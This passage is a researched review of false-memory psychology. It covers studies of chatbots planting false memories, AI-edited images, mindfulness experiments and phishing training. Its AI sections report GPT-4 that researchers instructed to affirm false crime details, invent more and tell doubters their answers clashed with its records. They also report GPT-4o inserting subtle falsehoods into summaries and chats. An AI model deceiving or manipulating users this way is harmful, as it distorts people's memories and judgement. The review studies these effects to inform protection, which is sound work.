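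Interviewers can even create memories of whole events. In "lost in the mall" studies, they tell adults that a relative said they once got lost in a shopping centre as a child, and encourage them to remember it. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites a recent replication in which 35% of people reported such a memory. It also cites a reanalysis of eight studies that tried to implant memories of childhood events in a total of 423 participants, which found false memories in 30% of cases. The rate was 46% when the suggestion included personal information and people had to imagine the event without seeing a photograph of it.

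Invented news can also create false memories. In *False Memories for Fake News During Ireland's Abortion Referendum* (2019), Gillian Murphy and colleagues showed 3,140 people six news stories about the campaign, two of them fabricated. Almost half said they remembered at least one of the fabricated events. Some may just have agreed that a plausible story sounded familiar, but more than a third of all participants reported a specific memory.

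### Two theories of why it happens

According to activation-monitoring theory, a false memory on the DRM task requires two things. The missing word has to come to mind, and the person has to misjudge why it did:

P(false memory) = P(the word comes to mind) × P(the person fails to reject it)

This may explain why people with a higher need for cognition make more errors on word lists but accept less misinformation. Suppose that thinking hard about a list raises the first probability from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers the second from 0.6 to 0.5. False memories then rise from 36% to 45%, even though the person checks more carefully. In the misinformation task, the false account gives everyone the wrong detail, so careful thinkers lose less from making connections and gain more from checking.

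Fuzzy-trace theory instead explains false memories by proposing that people store two records of an experience. The gist is its general meaning, and the verbatim trace holds exact details, such as how a word looked on the page. "Sleep" fits the gist of the list, and people who can no longer recall the exact words can't rule it out. The theory predicts that distinctive details will protect against false memories, and Ayache and colleagues cite studies in which pictures or varied fonts reduced them. They also cite a study in which people with Alzheimer's disease had fewer false memories than usual. A low score on this task therefore isn't always a good sign, because it can mean that someone failed to grasp what the words had in common.

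Both theories are compatible with source monitoring, which matters most when the error comes from another person or a chatbot. Memories don't include a record of their origin, so people infer it when they remember, from clues such as how vivid the memory is and whether they can place it in a scene. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, made this inference difficult by showing 309 people four similar videos of surveillance missions. Participants then watched someone describe the first mission with some details wrong. They found it harder to resist wrong details that came from the other three missions than details that appeared in none of the videos. If the same is true of conversations, a real fact that a chatbot puts in the wrong context should be harder to catch than a fact it invents.

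### Is anyone resistant to false memories?

A person who does well on one of these tasks won't necessarily do well on another. Bi Zhu and colleagues gave several hundred students both the DRM task and a misinformation task and reported in 2013 that errors on the two correlated at only about 0.12. James Ost and colleagues found no relationship in a smaller study, *False memory ≠ false memory* (2013). The correlations may be low partly because the tasks measure individuals imprecisely. If the tasks' reliabilities were 0.7 and 0.5, for example, an observed correlation of 0.12 would imply a true one of 0.12/√(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.20. That would still account for only 4% of the variation between people, so there is little basis for describing anyone as generally prone to false memories.

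Some abilities predict errors on particular tasks. In 2010, Zhu and colleagues gave 436 Chinese students a misinformation task and a set of cognitive tests. Students with higher intelligence, better working memory and sharper perception formed fewer false memories, but the correlations were modest. A good working memory may help mainly when people know what to look out for. Jason Watson and colleagues found in 2005 that people with high and low working memory capacity were about equally likely to falsely recall the missing DRM word. When the researchers explained the trick in advance, those with high capacity were better at avoiding this error.

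Interrogative suggestibility is the tendency to accept leading questions and to change answers under pressure. On the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, a person hears a short story and answers 20 questions about it, 15 of them leading. The interviewer then says the person made mistakes, whether or not they did, and repeats the questions. One score counts how many leading questions the person accepted at first, and another counts how many answers changed after the criticism. Someone who changes an answer may only want to satisfy the interviewer, so a high score does not prove their memory has changed. The scale is relevant to chatbots because a chatbot can also tell people they are wrong.

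Lindsey Wylie and colleagues concluded in a 2014 meta-analysis that older adults are usually more susceptible to misinformation about events. This fits the decline in source memory with age, because the misinformation task depends on remembering which of two recent sources contained a detail. Older people were still better than younger ones at judging headlines, which depends on what people know about the world.

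Politics also affects which false memories people form. In the Irish study, supporters of legalising abortion were more likely to remember an invented scandal about the campaign against it, and opponents were more likely to remember one about the campaign for it. This bias was stronger among people with lower cognitive ability. In the headline research, however, reflective people were at least as partisan as others, so the two findings don't support a single rule about how cognitive ability and reflection affect partisan bias.

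People with exceptional memories also form false ones. Lawrence Patihis and colleagues (2013) tested 20 people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can say what they did on almost any date since childhood, and 38 people of similar age and sex. Both groups falsely recognised the missing DRM words, and they were equally likely to say they had seen nonexistent footage of a plane crash. After receiving misleading information about a series of photographs, the people with exceptional memories made more errors overall than the comparison group. They may reconstruct their memories of their own lives as other people do, but with far more material.

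### What reduces false memories

The best-studied protection is a warning given after the misinformation but before the memory test. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 studies and found that these warnings cut the misinformation effect to less than half its size on average. The most effective kind seemed to be "enlightenment", in which researchers reveal the experiment's real purpose, so participants know that the account was meant to mislead them. However, Higham (2017) lists studies in which a warning removed the effect completely and others in which a robust effect persisted.

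Vague warnings may be too weak when it is hard to tell sources apart. Smołka and Rubínová told some participants that other people's reports might not match the event and that they should rely on their own memory. The warning reduced errors when people had to recognise the right answer, but not when they had to recall it, with or without cues.

Warnings can also make people reject accurate information. Smołka and Rubínová describe earlier experiments in which warned participants left out correct details because the discredited account had also mentioned them. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect. A study that scored only false details would not detect it.

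A more precise method is to ask people where each memory came from. For example, a researcher asks whether they remember a gun from the event, from the later account or from both, rather than just whether there was a gun. This usually reduces the misinformation effect, probably because people have to search their memory for details instead of answering yes or no from familiarity. It can only work while they still remember enough to tell the sources apart, so it should help more on the day of a conversation than months later.

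Warnings can weaken memories of events that never happened. In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (2021), Aileen Oeberst and colleagues implanted false childhood memories in students over three interviews. Under heavy suggestion, false memories developed in 56% of cases. A new interviewer then explained that memories can come from family stories or photographs, and that repeated interviews can create false ones. The rate fell to about 25%, roughly what it had been in the first interview, while memories of true events were much less affected. This is some of the best evidence that warning people their memories may be false can help them tell true memories from false ones. But the students were thinking about only a few events, and the warning came from someone who had not misled them.

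Evidence is mixed on whether recording one's own account of an event first protects against later misinformation. Fiona Gabbert and colleagues found in 2012 that witnesses who completed a detailed written interview soon after an event were less susceptible to later misinformation. But in 2009, Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich had found that people who took a memory test before hearing a misleading account made more errors afterwards. One explanation is that the test drew attention to particular details, so people learned the false versions better when the account mentioned them. In the meta-analysis of 480 studies, testing people after the event did not reliably increase or reduce the misinformation effect.

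Someone who keeps a written account can also reread it. Those experiments did not measure this benefit, because people had to answer from memory. The account may contain mistakes, but a later conversation cannot change it.

*Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation* explains that some people notice that an account contradicts what they saw but accept it anyway because they don't trust their own memory. *Inducing resistance to the misinformation effect by means of reinforced self-affirmation* tested a way to raise that confidence. Participants thought about their achievements and received positive feedback about their memory, and in two experiments they made fewer errors after misinformation. The method should help people who remember the event correctly, but it might make those who remember it wrongly just as reluctant to accept a correction.

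### Chatbots that ask leading questions

Chan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could create false memories in witnesses. They showed 200 people a silent security video of a shop robbery and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group had no interview. Another completed a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which took a false detail for granted, such as that the robbers had arrived by car when they had come on foot. A third answered the same questions from a "police chatbot" that followed a script and made no comments. In the fourth group, the chatbot used GPT-4 to comment on the answers. Everyone then answered questions about the video, and most did so again a week later. The table shows how many of the five false details they accepted on average.

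| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not reliably produce more false memories than the survey, so the chat format by itself probably adds little. GPT-4's comments seem to have caused the extra false memories. The researchers had instructed it to tell people who accepted a false detail that the detail fitted the evidence, and to add further details. When people disagreed, it could reply that their answer didn't match what most people had said. One participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, and the chatbot answered that this didn't match its records. The participant later reported having seen the tattoo.

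The false memories induced by the chatbot did not fade in a week, but the gap between people it interviewed and people who had no interview shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points because the second group had more false memories by then. That group had also seen the false details in the first memory test, so asking people whether they saw a tattoo may be enough to make some of them remember one later.

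The study also found about twice as much confidence in false memories after the GPT-4 interview as after no interview. At least part of this difference reflects more people having false memories, rather than people being surer of each one. Each false memory scored between 1 and 3 for confidence, so the average of 0.475 without an interview is possible only if people with no false memories counted as zero. The test also counted "yes" answers to the five critical questions as errors, so a chatbot that only made people more willing to say yes would seem to have changed their memories.

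### False details in ordinary conversation

A chatbot can create false memories without posing as the police. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article and then assigned them to one of five groups. Two groups read an honest or misleading AI summary of the article, two discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the fifth did neither. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the articles concerned elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain, and that the AI was GPT-4o. Participants then had to say which of 15 points had appeared in the article, of which ten had and five were false.

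People who talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones, so they became worse at telling true from false, not just more likely to say yes. The misleading summary had a much smaller effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe it as an increase in false memories, but Hedrih reports that it was too small to distinguish from chance. Each group had only 36 people, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

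In an example from the blog post *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, the chatbot mentioned a rumour that security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then asked how the person would balance security and privacy. The question encourages people to reason from the rumour instead of checking whether the article contained it. A leading question in a police interview works the same way, but a person talking to the chatbot may not feel that anyone is testing their memory.

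People may also lose track of which material came from AI. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested 101 people and found that they were poor at remembering whether a human or an AI had written something. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports an experiment in which 184 people developed ideas with and without a chatbot. When later asked to identify the source, they were less accurate about work that involved AI, especially if they had contributed one part and the AI another. In a persuasive conversation, people also mix their own thoughts with the chatbot's, so they may later remember its argument as their own.

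### Altered photographs and videos

The same team studied AI-edited pictures in *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024). They showed 200 people 24 photographs and, after two minutes of Pac-Man, a second set. Depending on the group, the second set contained the original photographs, the same photographs with 12 altered by AI, or five-second AI videos made from either of these. An edit might add a military vehicle or change a person's expression. People then answered questions about the originals.

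Some groups saw AI-altered versions of 12 of the photographs. For these 12, people who had seen only the originals gave false answers 18.9% of the time, compared with 31.4% for those who had seen the edited photographs and 38.7% for those who had seen videos made from the edited photographs. The rate for videos of unaltered photographs was 23.7%, not reliably different from the rate for the originals. A general tendency to say yes can't easily explain these results, because all groups did about equally well on the other 12 photographs and the questions covered both added and removed details.

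Every group saw a label describing the second set as enhanced by AI. The label evidently did not prevent the errors, but with no unlabeled group for comparison, the experiment cannot show whether it reduced them. Participants also knew that the pictures were "filtered", but not what the filter had changed. To find out, they would have had to compare each picture with their memory of the original.

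### Who was more affected by AI

The AI experiments have found no consistent pattern in who is vulnerable. In the robbery study, people who had used chatbots less formed more false memories, and so did people with more experience of AI technology in general. Chan and colleagues suggest that the second group knew AI but not the particular weaknesses of chatbots. The two kinds of experience presumably overlap, so their effects are hard to separate. People interested in crime investigations were also more susceptible, but this result (p = .012) would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the 17 characteristics tested.

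Chan and colleagues had predicted that age, gender and education would matter, but none of them reliably did, and neither did need for cognition or trust in the AI. With 50 people in each group, however, the study could easily have missed modest effects. The published model also gives only each characteristic's overall association with false memories, so it does not show whether the characteristic made the GPT-4 chatbot's influence larger or smaller.

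Younger people were slightly more affected by the edited photographs, the reverse of the usual age difference. Education, familiarity with AI filters and people's ratings of their own memory made no reliable difference to the photographs' effect. Because the results are so inconsistent, researchers can't yet identify who most needs protection, and precautions that anyone can use look more promising.

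### Testing the protections with AI

The strongest test of such precautions used an AI-written document instead of a conversation. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors made people's memory of the incident less accurate and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

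Some participants looked for errors in the report, and others watched footage from an officer's body camera. The article calls these safeguards largely effective, but a conference summary by the same researchers, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as partial. Looking for errors helps only if people remember enough to recognise one, whereas footage shows them the events again. In a conversation with a chatbot, people would have to look for errors while thinking of what to say next, and the chatbot could defend its errors when they objected.

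Two studies have had witnesses talk with chatbots that were not set up to mislead them. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had 28 people watch a 36-second robbery video and write a statement with GPT's help. In the group where GPT followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the event matched their actual recall better. With ordinary GPT, people who felt they understood the event clearly were more likely to trust its output. The study was very small and had no group that wrote without AI, so it can't show whether ordinary GPT did any harm or whether the protocol prevented it.

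In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam tested whether giving an early account helps witnesses remember an event. Ninety people witnessed a mock event, and two-thirds of them answered brief questions about it ten minutes later, either in person or through a chatbot that only collected their answers. In a full interview a week later, the chatbot group recalled an average of 56.7 correct details and the in-person group 52.5, compared with 38.2 for people who had given no early account. Accuracy was also higher in the early-account groups, at 89 to 90% compared with 85%. The experiment shows that an early account preserves memories, but nobody misled the witnesses during the week, so it didn't test whether an early account protects memories from a manipulative chatbot.

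None of these studies directly tests a protection during a conversation with an AI that is trying to plant false memories. The evidence for warnings after the event and source-monitoring instructions comes from human-made misinformation. Such warnings may well work after a chatbot conversation, as corrections did in the conspiracy experiments. But those corrections named each false claim, and the experiments measured belief, not memory. Someone who learns only that a chatbot was unreliable has to decide which of perhaps 37 claims to discard, and may discard true ones as well. Asking where each memory came from is more selective, but poor memory for what came from AI could make the question hard to answer.

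A written record depends less on memory than either of these. A witness who writes down what happened before opening a chatbot, or a reader who saves the original article, can later check their memory against it, even after forgetting which details the chatbot supplied. No experiment has measured how much this helps, and it works only if people suspect that a memory might be wrong or check routinely.

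## Mindfulness training

Mindfulness training teaches people to notice what they are thinking and doing as it happens, so it might help them pause to check where a claim or a memory came from. But some experiments suggest that it can also make people worse at telling what they saw from what they only thought of.

Jon Kabat-Zinn, who brought mindfulness into medicine, defined it as paying attention "on purpose, in the present moment, and non-judgmentally". Researchers study it as a trait, a state and a skill. The trait is how attentive and accepting people are in daily life, whether or not they have ever meditated, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. The state is the temporary frame of mind that a recording lasting 3 to 30 minutes is supposed to produce. The skill is learned in courses lasting weeks. We can learn little about people who have practised for years from an experiment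 that plays one recording to students who have never meditated.

In focused attention meditation, people concentrate on one thing, usually their breath, and return to it when their mind wanders. In open monitoring meditation, they observe breathing, sensations, sounds and thoughts as they arise, without choosing among them. *The Influence of Focused Attention and Open Monitoring Mindfulness Meditation States* (Bitton, Chatburn and Immink, 2023) explains that focused attention should strengthen people's control over distracting information, while open monitoring should loosen it.

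### Two opposed predictions

People sometimes agree to things without thinking, and paying attention might prevent this. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, someone asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the person asking had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, and 93% agreed if the person added "because I have to make copies", which is not a real reason. With 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason. Langer called the automatic response mindless. Her idea of mindfulness was active noticing and questioning, without meditation.

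The non-judgmental part of Kabat-Zinn's definition leads to the opposite prediction. Wilson, Mickes and colleagues (2015), in *Increased False-Memory Susceptibility Following Mindfulness Meditation*, start from the idea that the mental work of thinking of a word leaves traces in memory, which later help people recognise that the word came from their own mind. Meditators who watch their thoughts without working on them may form fewer of these traces, and would then find it harder to tell a word they thought of from a word they read.

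A person who practises letting thoughts pass without evaluating them might also accept a false claim without evaluating it. But accepting a feeling is different from accepting a claim. Someone could notice an urge to agree with a chatbot and still ask whether its evidence is any good.

### More false memories after 15 minutes

Wilson and colleagues tested their prediction with the word lists that lead people to remember a related word they never saw. In their first experiment, 153 students listened to a 15-minute recording that instructed them either to focus on their breath without judgment or to let their minds wander. They then saw 15 words such as "garbage", "waste" and "landfill". "Trash" was not on the list, but 39% of the meditators wrote it down, compared with 20% of the others. Both groups correctly recalled about seven words.

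A single list gives only one chance of a false memory per person, so the second experiment used six lists before the recording and six after it. Among its 140 students, the two groups showed no reliable difference in false recall before the recording. Afterwards, the meditators falsely recalled 34% of the missing words and the mind-wanderers 26%. The gap was smaller than in the first experiment but still statistically significant (p = .025).

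The third experiment tested recognition instead of recall. In it, 215 students studied one word from each of 100 pairs of associated words, such as "foot" and "shoe". They then saw one word from each pair and said whether they had studied it. Afterwards they meditated and repeated the task with 100 new pairs. After meditation they wrongly said they had studied 25% of the unstudied words, up from 20%, while the share of studied words they recognised hardly changed (71%, down from 72%).

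### Response bias or confused sources

The rise in errors could mean that meditation made people readier to say "old" to any word, which is response bias, or that words they had only thought of now seemed more like words they had seen. These explanations predict different results for the words people had actually studied. The table shows these predictions, calculated from the average rates in the third experiment using the signal detection model introduced earlier.

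| | Studied words called old | New words called old |
|---|---|---|
| Before meditation | 72% | 20% |
| Predicted after, if people only became readier to say "old" | 77% | 25% |
| Predicted after, if only the new words became more convincing | 72% | 25% |
| Observed after meditation | 71% | 25% |

Correct answers did not rise along with errors, as they should have if participants had simply become more willing to say "old". Discernment (d′) also fell, from 1.60 to 1.42, which a change in willingness alone cannot explain.

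The usual index of response bias, c, did move towards "old", from 0.15 to 0.085. Wilson and colleagues argue that this need not mean people adopted a laxer standard. The index measures the distance from a person's threshold to the midpoint between old and new words. If the new words become more convincing, the midpoint moves and c changes, even if the threshold does not. In the third row of the table, c falls from 0.13 to about 0.05 for this reason alone.

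They also considered whether meditators judged the words on the test by familiarity, without trying to recall where they had met each one. The simplest version of that explanation predicts fewer correct answers as well as more errors, so it fits the results less well.

The argument for the pattern is convincing, but the argument for its cause is weaker because everyone in the third experiment meditated, so there was no comparison group. The second test came after 100 earlier words and a long recording, so participants could have been less accurate because they were tired or confused the words with the first set. The first two experiments had comparison groups, but they measured recall and cannot separate the two explanations in this way.

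By contrast, another early study, *Mindfulness and False-Memories* (2016), found that mindfulness increased false memories that the test prompted but also increased correct recognition of studied words. In one experiment, Rosenstreich randomly assigned 29 students to five weeks of mindfulness practice and 22 to a waiting list. In a second, 21 students had a brief mindfulness session and 19 let their minds wander.

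When correct and false recognition rise together, people may have become more willing to answer "old". They may also have paid more attention to the lists, which would strengthen memory for the studied words and bring the missing word to mind more easily. Neither change would mean that meditation had damaged their ability to tell sources apart. The increase in false memories therefore matches Wilson and colleagues' finding but doesn't support their explanation. The groups had about 20 to 30 people, so the study is also weak evidence for any effect.

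### Failures to replicate

In *Exploring the impact of mindfulness on false-memory susceptibility* (2020), Sherman and Grange ran the best test of the original finding. They registered their predictions in advance, and the experimenters didn't know which group each participant was in. The 287 people in the analysis spent 15 minutes meditating, letting their minds wander or doing join-the-dots puzzles before studying 12 lists.

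| | Meditation | Mind-wandering | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied words recalled | 51% | 53% | 51% |
| Missing words falsely recalled | 37% | 37% | 33% |
| Missing words falsely recognised | 73% | 73% | 75% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The false recall data were about 9.5 times as likely if the three groups did not differ as if they did, and the false recognition data were about 21 times as likely. With roughly 95 people in each group, a direct comparison of two groups had about a 93% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Wilson and colleagues' first experiment, and about a 75% chance of detecting the smaller effect in their second. The replication therefore makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

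Sherman and Grange also found a problem with the original comparison. Scores on a questionnaire about people's present state of mind rose 15.8 points after meditation and 12.8 points after the mind-wandering recording, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores hardly changed after puzzles. Sitting quietly with a recording may feel much the same to people who have never meditated, whatever the recording tells them to do.

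Wilson and colleagues' second experiment also used unequal lists. Those studied after the recordings were about half as likely to bring the missing word to mind as those studied before, so false recall should have fallen in both groups. It stayed level among the mind-wanderers, which suggests that their recording may have raised false memories too. The difference between lists doesn't affect the comparison between groups after the recordings, because everyone studied the same lists. But the mind-wanderers' results undermine the claim that mind-wandering was a neutral baseline.

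In the replication, however, people who reported being more mindful after the task had slightly more false memories in both recall and recognition, whichever group they were in. Sherman and Grange had not planned this analysis and did not correct for the number of tests, and most of the p values were just below .05. People who feel mindful may also differ from others in ways unrelated to the recording.

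Other researchers have also failed to find an increase in false memories. *Mindfulness Meditation May Not Increase False-Memory and May Instead Protect from False-Memory Susceptibility* (Baranski and Was, 2017) compared meditation with mind-wandering in its first experiment and added a group that did puzzles in its second. Sherman and Grange report that false recall in the second experiment fell in all the groups and did not differ between them. An exploratory analysis suggested that it fell most among the meditators, but this is weak evidence that meditation protects against false memories. Some participants in the first experiment were also warned about the missing words, and the warning reduced false recognition while meditation had no effect.

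*Using a False Memory Paradigm to Understand the Cognitive Effects of Meditation* (Wendt, Bell and colleagues, 2021) found that meditation had no effect on recall immediately after each list. A day later, people who had done a body scan, moving their attention through the body, recognised fewer of both the missing words and the studied ones. This is the reverse of Rosenstreich's result, and the researchers suggest that meditators may have become more cautious about saying they recognised a word. In both studies, correct and false recognition rose or fell together, as they would if meditation changed people's willingness to say yes rather than their ability to tell sources apart.

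### Objects in a virtual city

Findings about memory for printed words may not apply to memory for things people see. Ayache and colleagues had 44 students listen to either a breathing meditation or a philosophical tale for 15 minutes and then walk through a virtual city. Seven stalls displayed 69 objects, such as fruit, tools and musical instruments, but left out the most typical item of each kind. Each group falsely recalled 9% of the missing items.

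The meditators were slightly better at distinguishing objects they had seen from objects they hadn't. On an index that runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, they scored 0.76 and the others 0.73, with no difference in response bias. The evidence that they did better is weaker than the p value of .02 suggests, because the analysis seems to have treated each person's four scores, one for each kind of wrong object, as if they came from different people. The meditators also spent 579 seconds in the city, compared with 500 for the others, and the extra time may have helped even though the researchers adjusted for it.

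The study avoids the mind-wandering problem, because the meditators reported much more awareness of their bodies than the people who heard the tale. They were also considerably sleepier, which matters for anyone planning to meditate before a difficult conversation. With 22 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate rise in false memories, and it can't show whether pictures protect people from an effect that words produce.

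### Focused attention against open monitoring

If styles of meditation affect attention differently, mixing them could explain the conflicting results. Bitton and colleagues predicted that focused attention would reduce false memories and open monitoring would increase them. In an online experiment during the pandemic, they gave 34 people with no meditation experience eight minutes of one or the other, with three word lists before and three after.

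False recall rose in both groups, from 17% to 52% with focused attention and from 22% to 46% with open monitoring. The two styles did not reliably differ. The size of the rise depended on which lists people saw first. With one order, false recall rose from 37% to 51%, which could be chance, and with the other it rose from 2% to 47%. The 2% was one false memory in 51 opportunities, far below what this task normally produces.

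Everyone in the study meditated, so the increase could have come from taking the tests a second time. With 16 people in one group and 18 in the other, the study could have detected only a large difference between the meditation styles, so whether the choice of style matters remains unknown.

### Timing and longer practice

No meta-analysis has settled whether mindfulness increases or reduces false memories. Metres and Nyhus (2025), in *Impacts of Mindfulness Meditation on Episodic Memory*, reviewed 26 papers without combining their results into one estimate, and concluded that it may do either. The studies they describe suggest that the timing of meditation may matter.

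Wilson and colleagues' participants meditated before they saw the words. Calvillo and colleagues had 228 people study the words first, then either meditate or solve multiplication problems. The meditators falsely recognised fewer of the missing words, and were less willing to say they had seen any word before. In experiments by Lloyd and colleagues, three minutes of meditation reduced false recognition when people meditated just before the test, but not when they meditated before studying the words. Meditating just before the test can't change what people stored, so it probably made them more careful about what they claimed to remember. Someone who wants to recall a chatbot conversation accurately may therefore do better to meditate before trying to remember it than before having it, though this is an inference from experiments with word lists.

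Longer training has also had mixed results. Metres and Nyhus report a 40-person trial in which a four-week course improved memory for sources, the ability Wilson and colleagues thought meditation impaired. But the comparison group was on a waiting list, and knowing they were getting no training may have affected how hard they tried.

In another trial, 48 adolescents took either an eight-week mindfulness programme or a course in social and emotional skills, then answered questions about an event. The mindfulness group was less accurate. This trial had a better comparison group and a more lifelike memory test, so it deserves some weight against the more optimistic result, but it was also small.

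Studies of trait mindfulness don't resolve the disagreement. In Ayache and colleagues' virtual city, people who said they tended not to react to their thoughts remembered more objects and were better at telling them from objects that weren't there. People who said they act with awareness were more likely to report vivid memories of absent objects. The study tested five aspects of mindfulness against many measures of memory in 44 people, so some of these associations may well be due to chance. Bitton and colleagues found no reliable link between trait mindfulness and false recall.

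### Misinformation, advertising and social pressure

Memory for words is at best indirect evidence about persuasion. Some evidence on belief in misinformation comes from questionnaires in which people describe both their mindfulness and their own behaviour. For example, Peerayuth Charoensukmongkol reported in 2016 that more mindful students in a Thai survey said they evaluated social media posts more carefully before believing or sharing them. People who think of themselves as attentive will probably also describe themselves as careful readers. Testing whether they read carefully would require showing them true and false posts.

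Experiments on social pressure and sales show that people comply less automatically when more is at stake, as in the photocopier experiment. Carrie Pollock and colleagues found in 1998 that improving an offer before the customer had answered increased sales of cheap boxes of chocolates but not of expensive ones. Both experiments varied the size of the request rather than the person's mindfulness. They suggest that attention protects people from empty reasons and sales tricks, but they don't show that training can make people attentive to small requests.

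In a 2012 randomized experiment, Esther Papies, Lawrence Barsalou and Ruud Custers taught people to view their reactions to pictures as passing mental events. Afterwards, pictures of attractive food no longer triggered an impulse to approach it. Advertisements often work by creating such impulses, but the experiment measured reactions to pictures, not purchases.

Andrew Hafenbrack, Zoe Kinias and Sigal Barsade reported in 2014 that a short breathing meditation made people less likely to continue with a losing investment just because of what they had already spent on it. Sellers exploit that tendency when they remind customers how much they have already put in. However, the comparison group listened to a recording with instructions to let their minds wander, a weakness the study shares with Wilson and colleagues' experiments.

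These findings concern impulses and habits of choice. When a chatbot argues with dozens of factual claims, someone who calmly observes their own reactions may still find the claims convincing. Mindfulness may therefore protect people better when an AI presses them to buy or sign something than when it argues about politics.

### Stop, think, check

Phishing messages try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful links, often by making them hurry. Companies usually train staff to follow rules, such as looking for misspelled addresses. In *Training to Mitigate Phishing Attacks Using Mindfulness Techniques* (2017), Matthew Jensen and colleagues compared this rule-based training with a short routine that told people to stop when a message asked them to do something, think about whether the request made sense, and check with somebody else if it seemed suspicious.

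The participants were 355 students and staff at an American university. Ten days after the training, the researchers sent them simulated phishing messages, some generic and some customised for the university. People who had learned the routine were less likely to fall for the messages than people who had learned the rules. This was especially true of people who were confident they could spot phishing, paid little attention to their email habits, or saw little risk online.

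The routine involved no meditation, and its last step has people seek help outside the message. The pause, the questions or the checking could each have produced the benefit, and comparing the routine with rule-based training can't separate their effects. Everyone at the university was also already receiving regular rule-based advice, so another lesson of that kind may have added little. People who had become reluctant to answer any email would have done just as well on this test.

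A much larger trial suggests that ordinary training achieves little. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large American hospital system over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely to fall for the simulated emails. The researchers also randomly assigned employees to receive different kinds of training, or none, when they clicked on a simulated phishing link. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's.

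The choice of message mattered far more than the training, which had an effect of 1.7 points. About 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update their email password, compared with about 31% who clicked on one about a supposed change to the holiday policy. An attacker can also try several messages to find one that works.

Most employees also spent a minute or less on the training page. Those who completed an interactive version did better later, but they chose to complete it and were probably more careful to begin with.

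Ho and colleagues did not test the stop-think-check routine, so their result doesn't contradict Jensen's. Jensen's university trial compared two lessons among study participants and tested them after ten days. Ho's hospital trial measured the effect of training given to all employees, including those who closed the training page. A better lesson might still help, but it would have to hold the attention of people who don't want it, and its effect would have to last longer than ten days.

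### Testing it against a persuasive AI

None of these experiments had people talk with an AI that was trying to influence them, so any protection in that setting is an inference. The routine should transfer best to a chatbot's requests for a signature, a donation or a purchase, because these have an obvious moment to stop, as a phishing email does just before the click. A political conversation may never reach such a moment, because people's opinions can shift a little with each reply. If they stop to question a claim, the chatbot can respond, so the check has to happen outside the conversation.

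Slowing down may help. The AI that beat champion debaters lost its advantage when researchers made its replies shorter and slower. But pausing does not shorten the reply a person has to read.

An adequate trial would randomly assign people to the stop-think-check routine, a meditation course, or an equally long activity such as listening to stories. Mind-wandering would be a poor comparison. Half of each group would talk to an honest AI and half to a misleading one, so that the trial could separate discernment from resistance. The researchers would measure beliefs before and after, and record whether people agreed to a real request at the end.

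Researchers should also test participants' memory a week later by asking whether each claim came from the chatbot, an article they had read beforehand or neither. Including true claims and claims that appeared in neither source would help distinguish confusion about sources from a general tendency to say yes. The test would show whether non-judgmental attention weakens memory for where claims came from, as Wilson and colleagues' theory predicts, even in people whose opinions don't change.

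Such a trial would need far more people than the meditation experiments had. If one kind of training reduced a misleading AI's effect by 5 points on a 100-point scale and left an honest AI's effect unchanged, the trial would need about 3,100 people for that training and its comparison group alone. This assumes a standard deviation of 25 points and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The virtual-city study had 44 participants, and the comparison of meditation styles had 34.

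## Warnings and knowledge of how AI persuades

People are more likely to stop and check a claim if they know someone is trying to persuade them. In the experiment with sponsored books, most people who talked to the persuasive chatbot never noticed any bias, so they had little reason to check. A warning can give people that reason in a few seconds. Some warnings have roughly halved an AI persuader's influence, but similar-sounding ones have had no detectable effect.

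The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published the persuasion knowledge model in 1994. It describes how people cope with persuasion by drawing on what they know about the topic, the persuader, and persuasion itself, including what persuaders want and which tactics they use. Once people see a remark as a tactic, they interpret it differently. For example, a shop assistant's compliment seems less friendly once the customer remembers that the assistant earns commission.

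Recognising a tactic doesn't always lead to resistance, because a person may still decide that the assistant is honest and take its advice. Recognition also takes attention. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani reported in 2000 that, unless a salesperson's hidden motive was obvious, people dealing with the salesperson were less likely to suspect it than people who only watched, because keeping up the conversation left them less capacity to think about motives. Someone reading 300-word replies from a chatbot is in a similar position, so learning the chatbot's purpose before the conversation starts should help.

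### Forewarning

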